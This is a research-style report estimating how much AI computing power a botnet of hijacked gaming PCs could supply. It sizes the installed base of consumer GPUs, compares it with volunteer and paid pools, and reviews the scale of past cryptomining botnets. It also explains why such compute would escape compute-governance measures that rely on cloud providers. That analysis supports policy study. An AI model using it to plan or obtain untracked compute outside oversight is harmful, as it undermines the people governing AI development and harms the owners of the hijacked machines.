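# Hijacked gaming PCs as a source of AI computing power

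## What a botnet of gaming PCs is and how its computing power is counted

A botnet is a set of computers that someone has infected with malware and controls remotely without their owners' consent. The word combines "robot" and "network", according to *Botnet*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST. Criminals use botnets to send spam, to flood websites with traffic and, for more than a decade, to mine cryptocurrency. Mining uses the hijacked machines' processors, and the most powerful processor in a gaming PC is usually on the graphics card. The same cards can run and train artificial intelligence (AI) models, which raises the question of how much AI computing power, or "compute", a botnet of gaming PCs could supply.

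Cryptojacking is the use of someone else's computer to mine cryptocurrency without permission. The security company Darktrace, in *What is Cryptojacking?*, describes mining as validating and recording transactions on a blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency. Miners compete to solve cryptographic puzzles and receive coins as a reward. In cryptojacking, the victim pays for the electricity. According to INTERPOL, the international police organisation, owners may notice a slow or overheating machine or a higher power bill, and criminals mainly mine Monero on personal computers. Monero's puzzle suits a computer's main processor (the CPU) better than its graphics card, so a very large Monero botnet may contain few graphics cards of any use for AI.

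A consumer GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip made for gaming PCs, laptops or personal workstations rather than data centres. To draw a game, it has to calculate the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, and the calculation is much the same for every pixel. Designers therefore fill the chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, whereas a CPU has a few powerful ones. NVIDIA's 2025 flagship gaming GPU, the GeForce RTX 5090, has 21,760 of the small units.

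Mining suits this design because a miner runs the same short calculation on different candidate numbers until one wins, and thousands can be tested at once. AI suits it because, according to NVIDIA, most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying and summing large grids of numbers. Recent gaming cards have special circuits for this, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. The company's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, comes from the same family of processors, but only two of its 66 processing clusters can render graphics (NVIDIA, 2022).

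### Counting operations

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does per second. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because some differ only in capitalization. For example, *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) uses "FLOPs" for an amount of work and "FLOPS" for a speed. The usual prefixes are tera (a trillion, 10^12), peta (10^15) and exa (10^18).

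How many operations a chip can do depends on how precisely it stores each number. Precision is a matter of bits: FP32 spends 32 bits on a number, FP16 spends 16, and so on down to FP4. Fewer bits make a coarser number, but one that takes less room and less time. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage and doubles the speed on the H100, by NVIDIA's account. The RTX 5090 follows the same pattern and then goes further, as the peak rates in NVIDIA's specification show:

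| Number format on the RTX 5090 | Trillion operations per second | The same, with sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 104.8 | – |
| FP16, Tensor Cores, sums kept in 32 bits | 209.5 | 419 |
| FP8, Tensor Cores, sums kept in 32 bits | 419 | 838 |
| FP4, Tensor Cores, sums kept in 32 bits | 1,676 | 3,352 |

The right-hand column gives rates with sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip some multiplications when a model's numbers contain zeros in a fixed, regular pattern. Nvidia counts the skipped work as done, which doubles the rate. A model without that pattern gets the "dense" rate in the middle column. Nvidia's retail page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, advertises "3352 AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second), which is the rate at the lowest precision with sparsity. That is 16 times the chip's dense 16-bit rate. All the figures are for a chip running at its boost clock, so even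 the dense ones are upper limits.

To compare large amounts of compute, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same peak rate. NVIDIA's data sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits with sparsity, so its dense rate is about 990 teraFLOP/s, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. By dense rate, an RTX 5090 is worth 0.21 of an H100. The RTX 5070, a cheaper card in the same range, has a dense rate of 61.7 teraFLOP/s and is worth 0.06, so it takes 16 of them to match one H100 on paper. Dividing the RTX 5090's advertised figure of 3,352 by 990 would give the mistaken result that one card equals more than three H100s.

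Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, uses dense 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones to convert chips into H100 equivalents. The choice usually makes no difference, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, because peak speed tends to rise as the bit width falls. An RTX 5090 counts as 0.21 of an H100 either way. The ratio is higher for jobs that tolerate 4-bit numbers, because the H100's data sheet lists no speeds below 8 bits. On those jobs, an RTX 5090 would on paper reach 85% of an H100's best dense rate. Epoch AI calls the H100 equivalent an imperfect proxy for real performance.

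A chip needs enough memory as well as speed. A graphics card's memory, called VRAM, has to hold whatever part of a model the card is working on. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes (GB) of VRAM, the RTX 5070 has 12 and the H100 has 80. Lower precision also reduces the memory a model needs. According to NVIDIA, the image generator FLUX.dev needs over 23 GB at 16 bits and under 10 GB at 4 bits. The 16-bit version therefore needs a top card such as the RTX 5090, while the 4-bit version can run on an ordinary one such as the RTX 5070.

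### What mining, running a model and training a model need

Mining is the easiest of the three jobs to spread across strangers' computers because it is divisible, meaning that it splits into independent pieces. Each machine can guess on its own, needs only a few bytes of instructions, and reports back only when it finds something. If one disappears halfway through, the others lose nothing. Anderson, who led the development of BOINC, a platform on which volunteers lend their computers to science, thinks scattered machines are best at large batches of jobs where the rate of completion matters but the waiting time for any one job does not. He thinks they do worse when a job needs extreme amounts of memory or a lot of communication per unit of computing.

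The work of running a finished model can also be divided among PCs, with each PC answering different requests, but only if the whole model fits on one card. The bottleneck is often different from the one in mining, though. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), the card has to read the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory. A card that serves one request at a time spends much of its time on this, so its memory speed matters more than its FLOP/s. The RTX 5090 can read 1,792 GB per second and the H100 3,350. By that measure the gaming card equals about half an H100, compared with 0.21 by FLOP/s, as long as the model fits into 32 GB.

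Training is harder. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives the standard estimate of the arithmetic, which is 6N operations per token of training text for a forward and backward pass through a model with N parameters. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^22 FLOP. One RTX 5090 running at its dense 16-bit peak would need nine years to do that arithmetic, while about 3,300 of them could do it in a day.

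Hijacked gaming PCs could do the arithmetic needed to train an AI model, but they could not easily train it, because training is coupled work, in which machines need each other's results as they go along. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model, works on its own share of the text, and combines its corrections with those of all the others after each pass. If the model is too big for one chip, the chips must split it between them and exchange intermediate results as well. Data centres have special equipment for these exchanges, and the link between neighbouring H100s carries 900 GB per second. A home internet connection is many thousands of times slower, although newer training methods let machines exchange updates far less often.

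### Why the total matters

Anyone who wants to oversee the development of powerful AI systems can control chips more easily than software. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the 2024 argument by Sastry and colleagues that authorities can detect, measure and withhold computing power, and that a handful of firms control the design and manufacture of the chips. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

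Seferis and Fist build on this with a practical proposal for catching developers who split a large training run into smaller pieces to stay below a reporting threshold. They assume, among other things, that fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training, that those providers can record what their machines are doing, and that they can check who their customers are. None of these assumptions holds for a hijacked home PC, which has no cloud provider to keep records or check customers, and whose owner doesn't know that someone else is using it.

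Counts of AI computing power commonly leave out gaming cards, which is harmless if scattered cards add up to very little. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, counting dedicated AI chips but not gaming cards. At full speed, 70,000 RTX 5090s would come to about 15,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.1% of that total.

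Policy researchers have mostly had to guess whether the cards add up to very little. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (July 2025), Kryś, Sharma and Egan describe centralised data centres as an attractive lever for governance because they are easy to detect and few parties own them, and then ask what happens if training moves elsewhere. They list "a precise estimate of computing power that could be pooled together from consumer GPUs" as one of the open tasks.

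They had willing contributors in mind. Their paper distinguishes "distributed" training, where one party coordinates several distant sites, from "decentralised" training, where a community supplies the machines and nobody is in charge. A botnet has features of both, because its hardware belongs to thousands of unconnected people but a single operator controls it. The estimate they asked for is still the right place to start, since a botnet can only use cards that exist.

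### From cards in the world to usable compute

Peak compute is the rate on the specification sheet. Effective compute is what useful work gets after idle hours, waiting and overhead. For a botnet of gaming PCs, the way from one to the other is a multiplication:

effective compute = installed base × reach × share of infected machines with a usable GPU × peak FLOP/s per GPU × available hours × utilisation

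- Installed base is the number of consumer GPUs in use at a given time, which is smaller than the number ever sold.
- Reach is the share of the installed base that malware has infected at one time.
- The share with a usable GPU removes infected machines whose graphics chip is too old, too weak or too short of memory for AI work.
- Peak FLOP/s per GPU is the dense 16-bit rate of a typical card in the botnet, not of the best one on the market.
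- Available hours are the share of the day in which an infected GPU is switched on, online and free of its owner's own use.
- Utilisation is the share of peak compute that a job achieves while it is running.

The answer is an average speed in FLOP/s. Multiplying it by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives the number of FLOP the botnet could do daily.

An earlier estimate of this kind came out too high. *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, by Anderson and Fedak, studied the PCs that volunteers had lent to SETI@home, a search for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, as of February 2006. The 331,785 machines had a combined speed of 535 teraFLOP/s. Anderson and Fedak multiplied this by 0.28 to account for hours when a PC was off or its owner had paused the program, other software on the machine, other volunteer projects, and the practice of giving each task to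 two computers as a check. The result was 149.8 teraFLOP/s, but the paper gives the rate that SETI@home actually sustained as about 60 teraFLOP/s in one place and 95.5 in another.

One possible reason is that Anderson and Fedak had to assume the factors were statistically independent. The botnet formula has the same weakness. People who buy the fastest cards probably also play the most, so the best hardware may have the fewest free hours. Multiplying the averages would then overstate the result.

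The formula also leaves out card memory and internet speed. Their effect depends on the job, so they don't belong in it as percentages. For example, a botnet with plenty of usable FLOP/s for a small model that fits on every card may have practically none for a model too large for any of them.

This is why theoretical compute is so different from compute that somebody can direct at a single task. Anderson multiplied the world's more than 2 billion consumer desktops and laptops by the 3 teraFLOP/s of a current model and got 6,000 exaFLOP/s. He then counted only the 5–10% of people who take part in volunteer computing once they hear about it, and only the hours when their machines are available, which left hundreds of exaFLOP/s. Volunteer projects were getting 0.093 exaFLOP/s from about 700,000 devices, or one part in 65,000 of the first figure. That is still only a few parts in ten thousand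 of the more cautious figure, presumably because most people have never heard of volunteer computing. Even the compute that a project has collected may not carry over to AI. Kryś and colleagues warn against treating the raw speed of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, as AI compute, because AI workloads are so different.

A botnet's operator does not have to persuade anyone to take part, but does have to infect each machine, keep control of it, and find it switched on when it is needed. A machine that drops out of divisible work does little harm because another can redo its piece, but in tightly coupled work the other machines may have to wait.

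## How many consumer GPUs exist and how many have been pooled with consent

Any count of the world's graphics cards has to start from sales or surveys, because nobody keeps a register of them. Analysts publish how many cards manufacturers ship, and Valve, which owns the PC games shop Steam, surveys its users' hardware every month. Both methods give a range of about 100 to 200 million cards in use in late 2026, and 150 million is a reasonable middle figure.

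This figure covers discrete GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory. Most PCs have only integrated graphics, a small GPU inside the main processor that shares the computer's main memory. Integrated GPUs are far more common, but most are too slow to add much AI computing power.

### Cards shipped

Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, counts shipments of add-in boards, the graphics cards that plug into desktop PCs. Its release *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* put shipments for the second quarter of 2026 at 12.5 million, up from the 11.6 million that *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (2025) gave for the same quarter a year earlier. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, reported the firm's numbers for 2023 and 2024. Together these sources cover all but two of the quarters since the start of 2023. In the totals below, each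 missing quarter is the average of the quarters on either side.

| Period | Desktop graphics cards shipped |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 30 million |
| 2024 | 35 million |
| 2025 | 44 million |
| First half of 2026 | 24 million |
| Total | 133 million |

The number in use could be higher than this because many cards last more than five years. The RTX 3060, for example, went on sale in early 2021 and was still the second most common card on Steam in November 2026. The number could also be lower because some new cards replace old ones. Manufacturers shipped 12.5 million cards in the second quarter of 2026 but only 14 million desktop processors, and many office desktops never get a card, so a good part of those cards must have gone into PCs that already had one. Shipment data don't show whether the old cards were passed to relatives, sold second-hand or put in a drawer. Some cards also go into workstations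 and rendering farms.

Jon Peddie Research publishes forecasts of the number of graphics cards in use, but they change a lot. Its *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) forecast 119 million cards in use by 2028. Nine months later, the firm's forecast for the same year was 163 million. The latest is 193 million by 2030. A spread that wide suggests that the forecasts depend mostly on the assumed average life of a card, which nobody observes directly.

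All these numbers exclude laptops. Jon Peddie Research's *3Q25 GPU Shipments Up 2.5% as Data Center GPUs Surge 145%* (2025) counted 76.6 million PC graphics processors of every kind in a quarter when only 12.0 million were desktop cards. Most of the other 64.6 million were integrated, but they also include the discrete chips in gaming laptops. Those chips are common. In one survey from summer 2026, the laptop version of the RTX 4060 was the second most popular GPU on Steam.

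Nvidia said in January 2024 that more than 100 million PCs and workstations had RTX GPUs, its name for cards with Tensor Cores. Manufacturers have shipped about 103 million desktop cards since then. TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia's share of the market was already 88% in the second quarter of 2024, so at least 90 million of those cards were Nvidia's. If half of them replaced an older RTX card, there would now be around 145 million machines with RTX GPUs, not counting new laptops.

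### Steam's users

Valve reported 132 million monthly Steam users for 2021. Estimating how many have discrete cards requires excluding those with integrated graphics. *Steam Hardware Survey* (Judd, 2026) gives Nvidia 72.3% of surveyed systems in November 2026, AMD 19.2% and Intel 8%. Nearly all of Nvidia's PC chips are discrete and most of Intel's are integrated, while AMD sells many of both. Counting all of Nvidia's share, half of AMD's and none of Intel's gives 82%, or 108 million cards.

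Steam's record for simultaneous users rose from about 27 million in 2021 to over 41 million in 2025. If the number of monthly users has grown in proportion, it is now about 200 million, and those users have 164 million discrete graphics cards.

The number of Steam users differs from the number of PCs, most clearly in internet cafés, where dozens of customers may log in to one machine in a month. Valve admitted in 2018 that its survey had overcounted café customers for seven months, and changed its method. Cafés are especially common in China, and the survey's results still shift with the number of Chinese users it reaches. The RTX 5070 also led the table in February and September 2026, and according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey*, both results came with big spikes in users whose language was Simplified Chinese. The sample was steadier in November.

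Steam also misses some GPU owners. Someone who plays only *Fortnite* or *League of Legends* may never open it, and neither may an architect or video editor with an expensive card in a personal workstation. The survey covers only users who agree to take part. There is no good way to tell whether the undercount from missing owners is larger than the overcount from shared machines. The case for 150 million is that it lies between the two Steam estimates and close to what Nvidia's figure and the shipments imply.

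### The error in the memory figures

The Steam survey is also the best public source on how much memory gaming cards have. Here its recent figures contain an obvious mistake. The Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) gives these shares for November 2026:

| VRAM | Share of surveyed systems |
|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35.01% |
| 12 GB | 20.81% |
| 16 GB | 17.07% |
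| 24 GB | 2.32% |

In Steam's July survey, 16 GB had been the most common VRAM size, at 25.90%, just ahead of 8 GB at 25.32%. HotHardware didn't believe this, because the most popular cards were older or cheaper models with 8 or 12 GB. The highest-ranked card available with 16 GB was the RTX 5060 Ti, eight places down the list with 2.4%, and the survey doesn't separate its 16 GB and 8 GB versions. HotHardware guessed that Steam was counting the memory that integrated graphics borrow, or misreading a computer's ordinary memory as VRAM.

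November's numbers support that guess. TechPowerUp reports that the shares of 8 GB and 12 GB cards each rose by about 8 percentage points that month and the share of 16 GB cards fell by 9.28, while the shares of individual card models barely changed. Tens of millions of people did not replace their graphics cards in four weeks, especially not with cards that have less memory. TechPowerUp suspects a bug in how Steam reports VRAM, though Valve has not confirmed one, and Judd thinks the swings look like a sampling error or a change in detection.

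Such a bug could arise on PCs that have both an integrated GPU and a graphics card. Windows lets integrated graphics borrow up to half of a computer's ordinary memory. If Steam read the integrated GPU instead of the card, a PC with 32 GB of ordinary memory would appear to have 16 GB of VRAM, and 37% of surveyed systems have 32 GB. This conjecture would explain why the reported share of PCs with 16 GB of VRAM was too high until October.

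The model table is the most reliable part of the survey because the error barely affected it. November's memory figures are better than July's because they fit the popular GPU models, though they may still be off by several points. The combined share of systems with 12 GB or 16 GB is steadier, at about 39% in October and 38% in November. It is therefore safer to say that roughly four in ten systems have at least 12 GB than to make any claim about 16 GB alone.

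### From cards to FLOP/s

No single card is typical. The RTX 5070, the most common model in November, was in only 3.68% of systems, so an average should cover several models, each weighted by its share.

A graphics card's maximum speed can be calculated from its specifications. The RTX 3060 has 3,584 cores, each of which can do two operations per clock tick, and its clock runs at up to 1.78 billion ticks per second. That makes 3,584 × 2 × 1.78 billion = 12.76 trillion 32-bit operations per second. On Nvidia's recent gaming cards, such as the RTX 5090, the dense 16-bit rate with sums kept in 32 bits is twice the ordinary 32-bit rate, so the RTX 3060 can do 25.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

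| Card | Share of Steam systems | Dense 16-bit peak, teraFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 3.68% | 61.7 |
| RTX 4060, laptop version | 3.64% (July) | about 25 |
| RTX 3060 | 3.57% | 25.5 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 2.4% (July) | 47.4 |
| Radeon RX 9070 XT | 1.68% | 195 |

The weighted average of the four Nvidia cards is 39 teraFLOP/s. Adding AMD's RX 9070 XT raises it to 57, because that card's theoretical peak is more than three times the RTX 5070's. A model with so small a share should not change the estimate for all GPUs this much, especially since most older AMD cards have no comparable matrix circuits.

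These five models cover only 15% of systems. The rest include many old cards without Tensor Cores, such as the GTX 1650 (about 6 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits), and a few very fast ones, such as the RTX 4090 (165 teraFLOP/s). An average of 40 teraFLOP/s per card seems about right, though it could plausibly be 30 or 50.

The world total is then:

150 million cards × 40 trillion FLOP/s = 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s

That is about 6 million H100-equivalents. The low end of both ranges (100 million cards at 30 teraFLOP/s) gives 3 million, and the high end (200 million at 50) gives 10 million. These figures assume that every discrete consumer GPU runs at full speed at the same time, which will never happen.

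The total computing power is also unevenly spread. Cards with 24 GB are nearly all top models of their generation, with speeds from about 70 to 165 teraFLOP/s. If they average 120, the 2.32% of systems that have them hold about 7% of the compute. A sample of infected PCs could therefore be much faster or slower than average, depending on whose PCs they are.

### Dedicated AI chips are growing much faster

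Epoch AI's latest estimate, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), is that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of dedicated AI chips by the end of 2025. The January 2026 estimate was 15 million. Perhaps 16 million of the 20 million were running, if a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, or 12 million if it takes six. On paper, the world's gaming cards thus had somewhat under a third of the computing power of the AI chips sold by then.

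The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips and its 90% confidence intervals mostly span a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* leaves out Nvidia's gaming GPUs, so nothing is counted twice.

Until some time in 2024, the world probably had more AI compute in gaming PCs than in data centres, at least by peak FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists quarterly sales that add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2022 and 2023, all from Nvidia and Google. Nvidia counted 100 million RTX machines at the end of 2023. At 30 teraFLOP/s each, those machines would have come to about 3 million H100-equivalents.

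The same Epoch AI analysis put the growth of total AI compute at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT's release. Growth has since slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter rose roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* put the growth in total capacity over the latest year at 2.6-fold. If that rate holds to the end of 2026, the stock of AI compute will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents, and gaming cards will equal about 12% of it.

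Sales of gaming compute are growing by less than 20% a year. Desktop card shipments rose by 6.6% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and new cards are not much faster than the ones they replace. The RTX 5060 of 2025 has a dense 16-bit peak of about 38 teraFLOP/s, against 25.5 for the RTX 3060 of 2021, an improvement of about 10% a year. Manufacturers shipped about 47 million desktop cards in the 12 months to June 2026. At a generous 60 teraFLOP/s each, those cards total 2.9 million H100-equivalents, about as much as AI chip makers sell every month.

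So the share of the world's AI compute that a botnet could hold is shrinking, even if the botnet grows as fast as the gaming market. The absolute amount it could hold is still rising slowly.

### What owners have contributed willingly

Owners have lent or rented out large numbers of GPUs through shared computing networks, and the size of those networks shows how many of the consumer GPUs in use anyone has pooled with consent.

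The volunteer computing project Folding@home peaked in 2020, when it began studying the proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19 and people stuck at home with idle PCs signed up in huge numbers. Kryś and colleagues report that it reached 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPUs, and describe it as the first pool of computers to pass 10^18 FLOP/s. They calculated that the GPUs supplied about 94% of that speed, even though there were 17 CPUs for every GPU. The size of a botnet is therefore a poor guide to its computing power without a count of its graphics cards.

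Folding@home's 280,000 GPUs equal 0.19% of today's 150 million cards, or about one in 540. The project had exceptional publicity and a widely supported cause, but participation fell as the COVID-19 emergency faded.

Money did far more. Until September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency ether by mining on the Ethereum network, and graphics cards were good at it. Nobody counted the cards, but the network's total speed was public. At the peak, in the spring of 2022, it was about 10^15 hashes (guesses at the puzzle) per second. An older card such as the Radeon RX 580 made about 30 million guesses per second, an RTX 3070 about 60 million and an RTX 3080 nearly 100 million. At an average of 50 million:

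10^15 ÷ 50 million = 20 million cards

The estimate would be 33 million if every miner had used the oldest of these cards, and 10 million if every miner had used the fastest. Some miners used specialised machines instead of graphics cards, so all three figures are somewhat too high.

Ethereum mining drew in the equivalent of about 13% of today's installed base, or about 70 times as many cards as Folding@home. Many were old models without Tensor Cores. At 15 teraFLOP/s each, 20 million cards would equal about 300,000 H100s. The 2022 entries in Epoch AI's sales table add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, so on paper the Ethereum fleet roughly matched that year's sales of Nvidia's and Google's AI chips.

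Much of the mining fleet was never in gaming PCs, so it doesn't follow that one gaming PC in eight was mining. Miners bought cards in bulk, put six or more on a frame with one cheap processor, and ran them day and night in garages and warehouses. Shipments reflect this bulk buying. Manufacturers sold 12.7 million desktop cards in the third quarter of 2021, according to TechPowerUp, but only about 6 million a quarter in the first half of 2023, after mining on Ethereum had ended. The general slump in PC sales after the pandemic explains part of the fall. The 20 million is a better guide to how many cards people will assemble when the cards pay for themselves than to what share of ordinary owners will lend theirs.

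Salad, an American company that pays gamers for the use of their PCs when they are not playing, comes closer to testing whether ordinary owners will take part. It started with cryptocurrency mining, then began renting the cards to businesses after Ethereum dropped mining. Many of those businesses run AI models on them. Reports in 2026 put Salad's network at about 60,000 GPUs active each day, or 0.04% of the installed base. If these were average cards, their combined peak computing power would equal about 2,400 H100s. Even if all were RTX 5090s, it would equal fewer than 13,000.

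| Pool | GPUs | As a share of 150 million | Why owners joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, 2020 | 280,000 | 0.19% | To help research during the pandemic |
| Ethereum mining, 2022 | about 20 million | 13% | Profit, often with cards bought for the purpose |
| Salad, 2026 | about 60,000 a day | 0.04% | Small payments for idle time |

Electricity probably explains much of the gap between Ethereum and Salad. An RTX 5070 running all day at its full 250 watts uses 6 kilowatt-hours, which cost about a dollar at typical US household prices. At the height of the mining boom in 2021, a good card could earn several dollars a day, far more than its electricity cost. A network that rents out gaming cards has to compete with data centres, whose chips need much less power for the same work. Epoch AI estimated that the 15 million H100-equivalents in its January count would draw a little over 10 gigawatts,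 or about 670 watts each. The sixteen RTX 5070s that match one H100 on paper draw up to 4,000 watts, which leaves little money to pay their owners.

The low numbers for Folding@home and Salad are not an upper limit on the size of a botnet, because they reflect how many owners consented, and a botnet's operator doesn't need consent. The operator also pays neither the owner nor the electricity company, so even cards too old or inefficient to be profitable in a paid network would be worth hijacking. Infecting one card in 540 would be enough to match Folding@home's peak.

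However, the voluntary pools had advantages that an intruder lacks. Volunteers left their PCs on for the project, and miners bought better cooling and fixed machines that crashed. The owner of a hijacked PC does none of this for the intruder, and will try to remove the program if they find it. Folding@home and Ethereum also split their work into small independent jobs. Their size is good evidence that millions of scattered cards can do such jobs, but not that the cards could train a large model together.

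## How many machines GPU-mining botnets have reached

The size of a botnet depends on how many machines malware can infect and keep. Security companies publish many figures for this. The figures measure different things, though, and news reports often treat them as interchangeable. Four counts need separating:

- Machines ever infected are all those that have carried the malware since it appeared, including the ones that owners have since cleaned.
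- Machines infected at once are those that carry it on a given day. Reach is this number divided by the installed base.
- Machines online at once are infected machines that are switched on and connected at a given moment.
- Machines whose GPU does work are those on which the malware is actually using the graphics card.

Only infected machines that do work on their GPUs supply AI computing power, and hardly anyone has published a count of them for any botnet. Estimates have to rely on indirect evidence, such as which mining program the malware installed, which coin it mined and how much it earned.

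Researchers often publish counts of IP addresses, which identify internet connections, instead of counts of machines. Many home internet providers change a customer's address from time to time, so one PC can be counted several times. Antivirus companies also count "samples", which are distinct malware files. The number of samples can be higher or lower than the number of infected computers, because one computer may hold several samples and many computers may hold copies of the same one.

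### Bitcoin botnets, 2011–2014

Criminals were using victims' graphics cards to mine Bitcoin by 2011. Zscaler, a security company, described malware from that year called Trojan.Badminer, which ran one of two mining programs depending on the infected PC. One of the two, Phoenix Miner, ran on the graphics card.

Mining botnets are easier to measure than most because payments to their operators can be traced. Most of these botnets mine through pools, services that combine the work of many miners and divide the reward, so the malware must specify which account to credit. For *BOTCOIN* (2014), Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues collected more than 2,000 pieces of mining malware, extracted the account details, and looked up the payments in Bitcoin's public ledger. Some pool operators also gave them information about suspicious customers. Ten operations had earned at least 4,500 bitcoins in two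 years, according to UC San Diego's *Using stolen computer processing cycles to mine Bitcoin*.

A botnet named BMControl earned about 3,000 bitcoins. Its machines fetched their instructions from a public web page whose counter had recorded over 8 million visits. Antivirus data suggested that about 200,000 PCs were infected, but the counter's rate of increase suggested that only about 16,000 were active on a given day.

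BMControl's speed also shows that it mined almost entirely on CPUs. The botnet averaged 3.75 million hashes per second per active machine. At the time, a low-end PC managed about 4 million on its CPU alone, a PC with a modest graphics card about 100 million, and the best gaming card about 500 million. If even 4% of BMControl's machines had mined on modest cards, those cards alone would have pushed the average above 3.75 million.

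The size of the FeodalCash botnet is harder to estimate because its mining program could use GPUs. The botnet peaked at almost 250 billion hashes per second, the output of 62,500 low-end PCs, 2,500 modest graphics cards or 500 of the best ones, all running without interruption. Nobody can say which figure is closest without knowing the mix of hardware.

One botnet in the study targeted gamers with malware disguised as a game. It averaged about 4 billion hashes per second on one pool over two months. The researchers estimated that it had 80 machines if all were typical gaming PCs, or 1,000 if they were ordinary PCs mining on their processors. Either size is very small, and few other estimates have been published for botnets aimed at gaming PCs.

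ZeroAccess, a Windows botnet that appeared in late 2010, was far larger. It was built for mining and for click fraud, in which infected PCs generate fake clicks on advertisements. The security company Sophos found that it had infected more than 9 million machines over its lifetime and held about 1 million at any one time, according to The Register's *Crooks can milk '$100k a day' from 1-million-zombie ZeroAccess army* (2012). Symantec, another security company, used a figure of 1.9 million machines to calculate the botnet's electricity use. Wyke (2013), a Sophos researcher, assumed that 500,000 machines were each mining at 4 million hashes per second.

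The only ZeroAccess mining account with a recorded speed peaked at about 20 billion hashes per second in February 2013. At Wyke's rate per machine, that speed would require about 5,000 machines.

| What the figure describes | ZeroAccess machines |
|---|---|
| Ever infected, by 2012 | more than 9 million |
| Infected at once | 1–1.9 million |
| Assumed to be mining | 500,000 |
| Full-time equivalent of one mining account at its peak | 5,000 |

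The botnet probably had other accounts, so 5,000 is a minimum. But its operators had little reason to mine. Wyke calculated that 500,000 mining machines would have earned about $6,400 a day with a bitcoin at $100, while click fraud brought in $90,000 to $200,000. The operators eventually turned the mining off.

Bitcoin mining on PCs soon stopped paying. Specialised chips did the same work far more efficiently, and the mining puzzle became harder as more of them joined the network. UC San Diego reports that a botnet of 10,000 PCs could make about $100 a day at the height of the boom and less than $10 by early 2014. Huang and colleagues concluded that mining alone had covered a botnet's costs through 2012 and into early 2013 but was unlikely to do so any longer, although it could still bring extra income to a botnet built for something else.

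Graphics cards delayed the decline. In November 2013, 10,000 low-end PCs would have earned about $31 a day on their processors. If 1,000 of them also had modest graphics cards, those cards would have added $75 a day. CoinDesk's *McAfee Report* (2014) mentions a botnet designed specifically for powerful gaming PCs. Yet the security company McAfee concluded that year that mining on infected PCs was futile, even with free hardware and electricity. According to The Register (2014), McAfee blamed the rising difficulty of mining and the steady loss of machines as antivirus software detected the malware.

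### Monero botnets up to 2019

Monero, launched in 2014, made mining on infected PCs worthwhile again. Its mining puzzle needs fast memory access as well as arithmetic, which reduces the advantage of specialised chips, and its developers changed the puzzle periodically to discourage people from building such chips. Monero also hides who pays whom, so researchers can't trace payments in its ledger as Huang and colleagues did with Bitcoin.

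Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, used data from mining pools, many of which publish how much they have paid to a given wallet. They started with 4.5 million malware samples, identified 1.2 million connected with mining, and extracted the wallet addresses. They then grouped samples that shared a wallet, a download server or other infrastructure into campaigns.

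The 1.2 million "malicious miners" in the study are files, including about 213,000 helper programs that don't mine, so the count doesn't measure how many computers were infected. The earnings are more informative. The researchers found 2,235 Monero campaigns that had earned about 741,000 coins (XMR), or 4.37% of all the Monero in circulation. The ten largest campaigns earned 60% of those coins. The true total is higher, because one pool that criminals used heavily doesn't publish its payments.

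Most of this evidence concerns CPUs. However, the study's data end in April 2019, and Monero didn't adopt its current puzzle, RandomX, which favours CPUs, until that November. Graphics cards were competitive under the earlier puzzles, so some campaigns probably used them. The mining programs the researchers identified don't show how many did. XMRig, the most common in Monero campaigns, was best known as a CPU miner, while Claymore, the next most common, had versions for both CPUs and graphics cards.

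The choice of coin is better evidence of GPU mining. Of the campaigns whose currency Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil could identify, 132 mined Ethereum, which was impractical without a graphics card, and 178 mined Zcash, which ran best on GPUs. Together they make up about 7% of the campaigns with a known currency, so GPU mining by malware was uncommon, at least by number of campaigns. The researchers measured earnings in detail only for Monero, so the number of graphics cards behind those 310 campaigns is unknown.

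A pool operator told the researchers how many IP addresses had connected for two wallets. Both wallets belonged to the most profitable campaign, which the researchers named Freebuf.

| Freebuf wallet | IP addresses | XMR earned | XMR per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,352 | 362.6 | 0.07 |
| Second | 8,099 | 1,283.7 | 0.16 |

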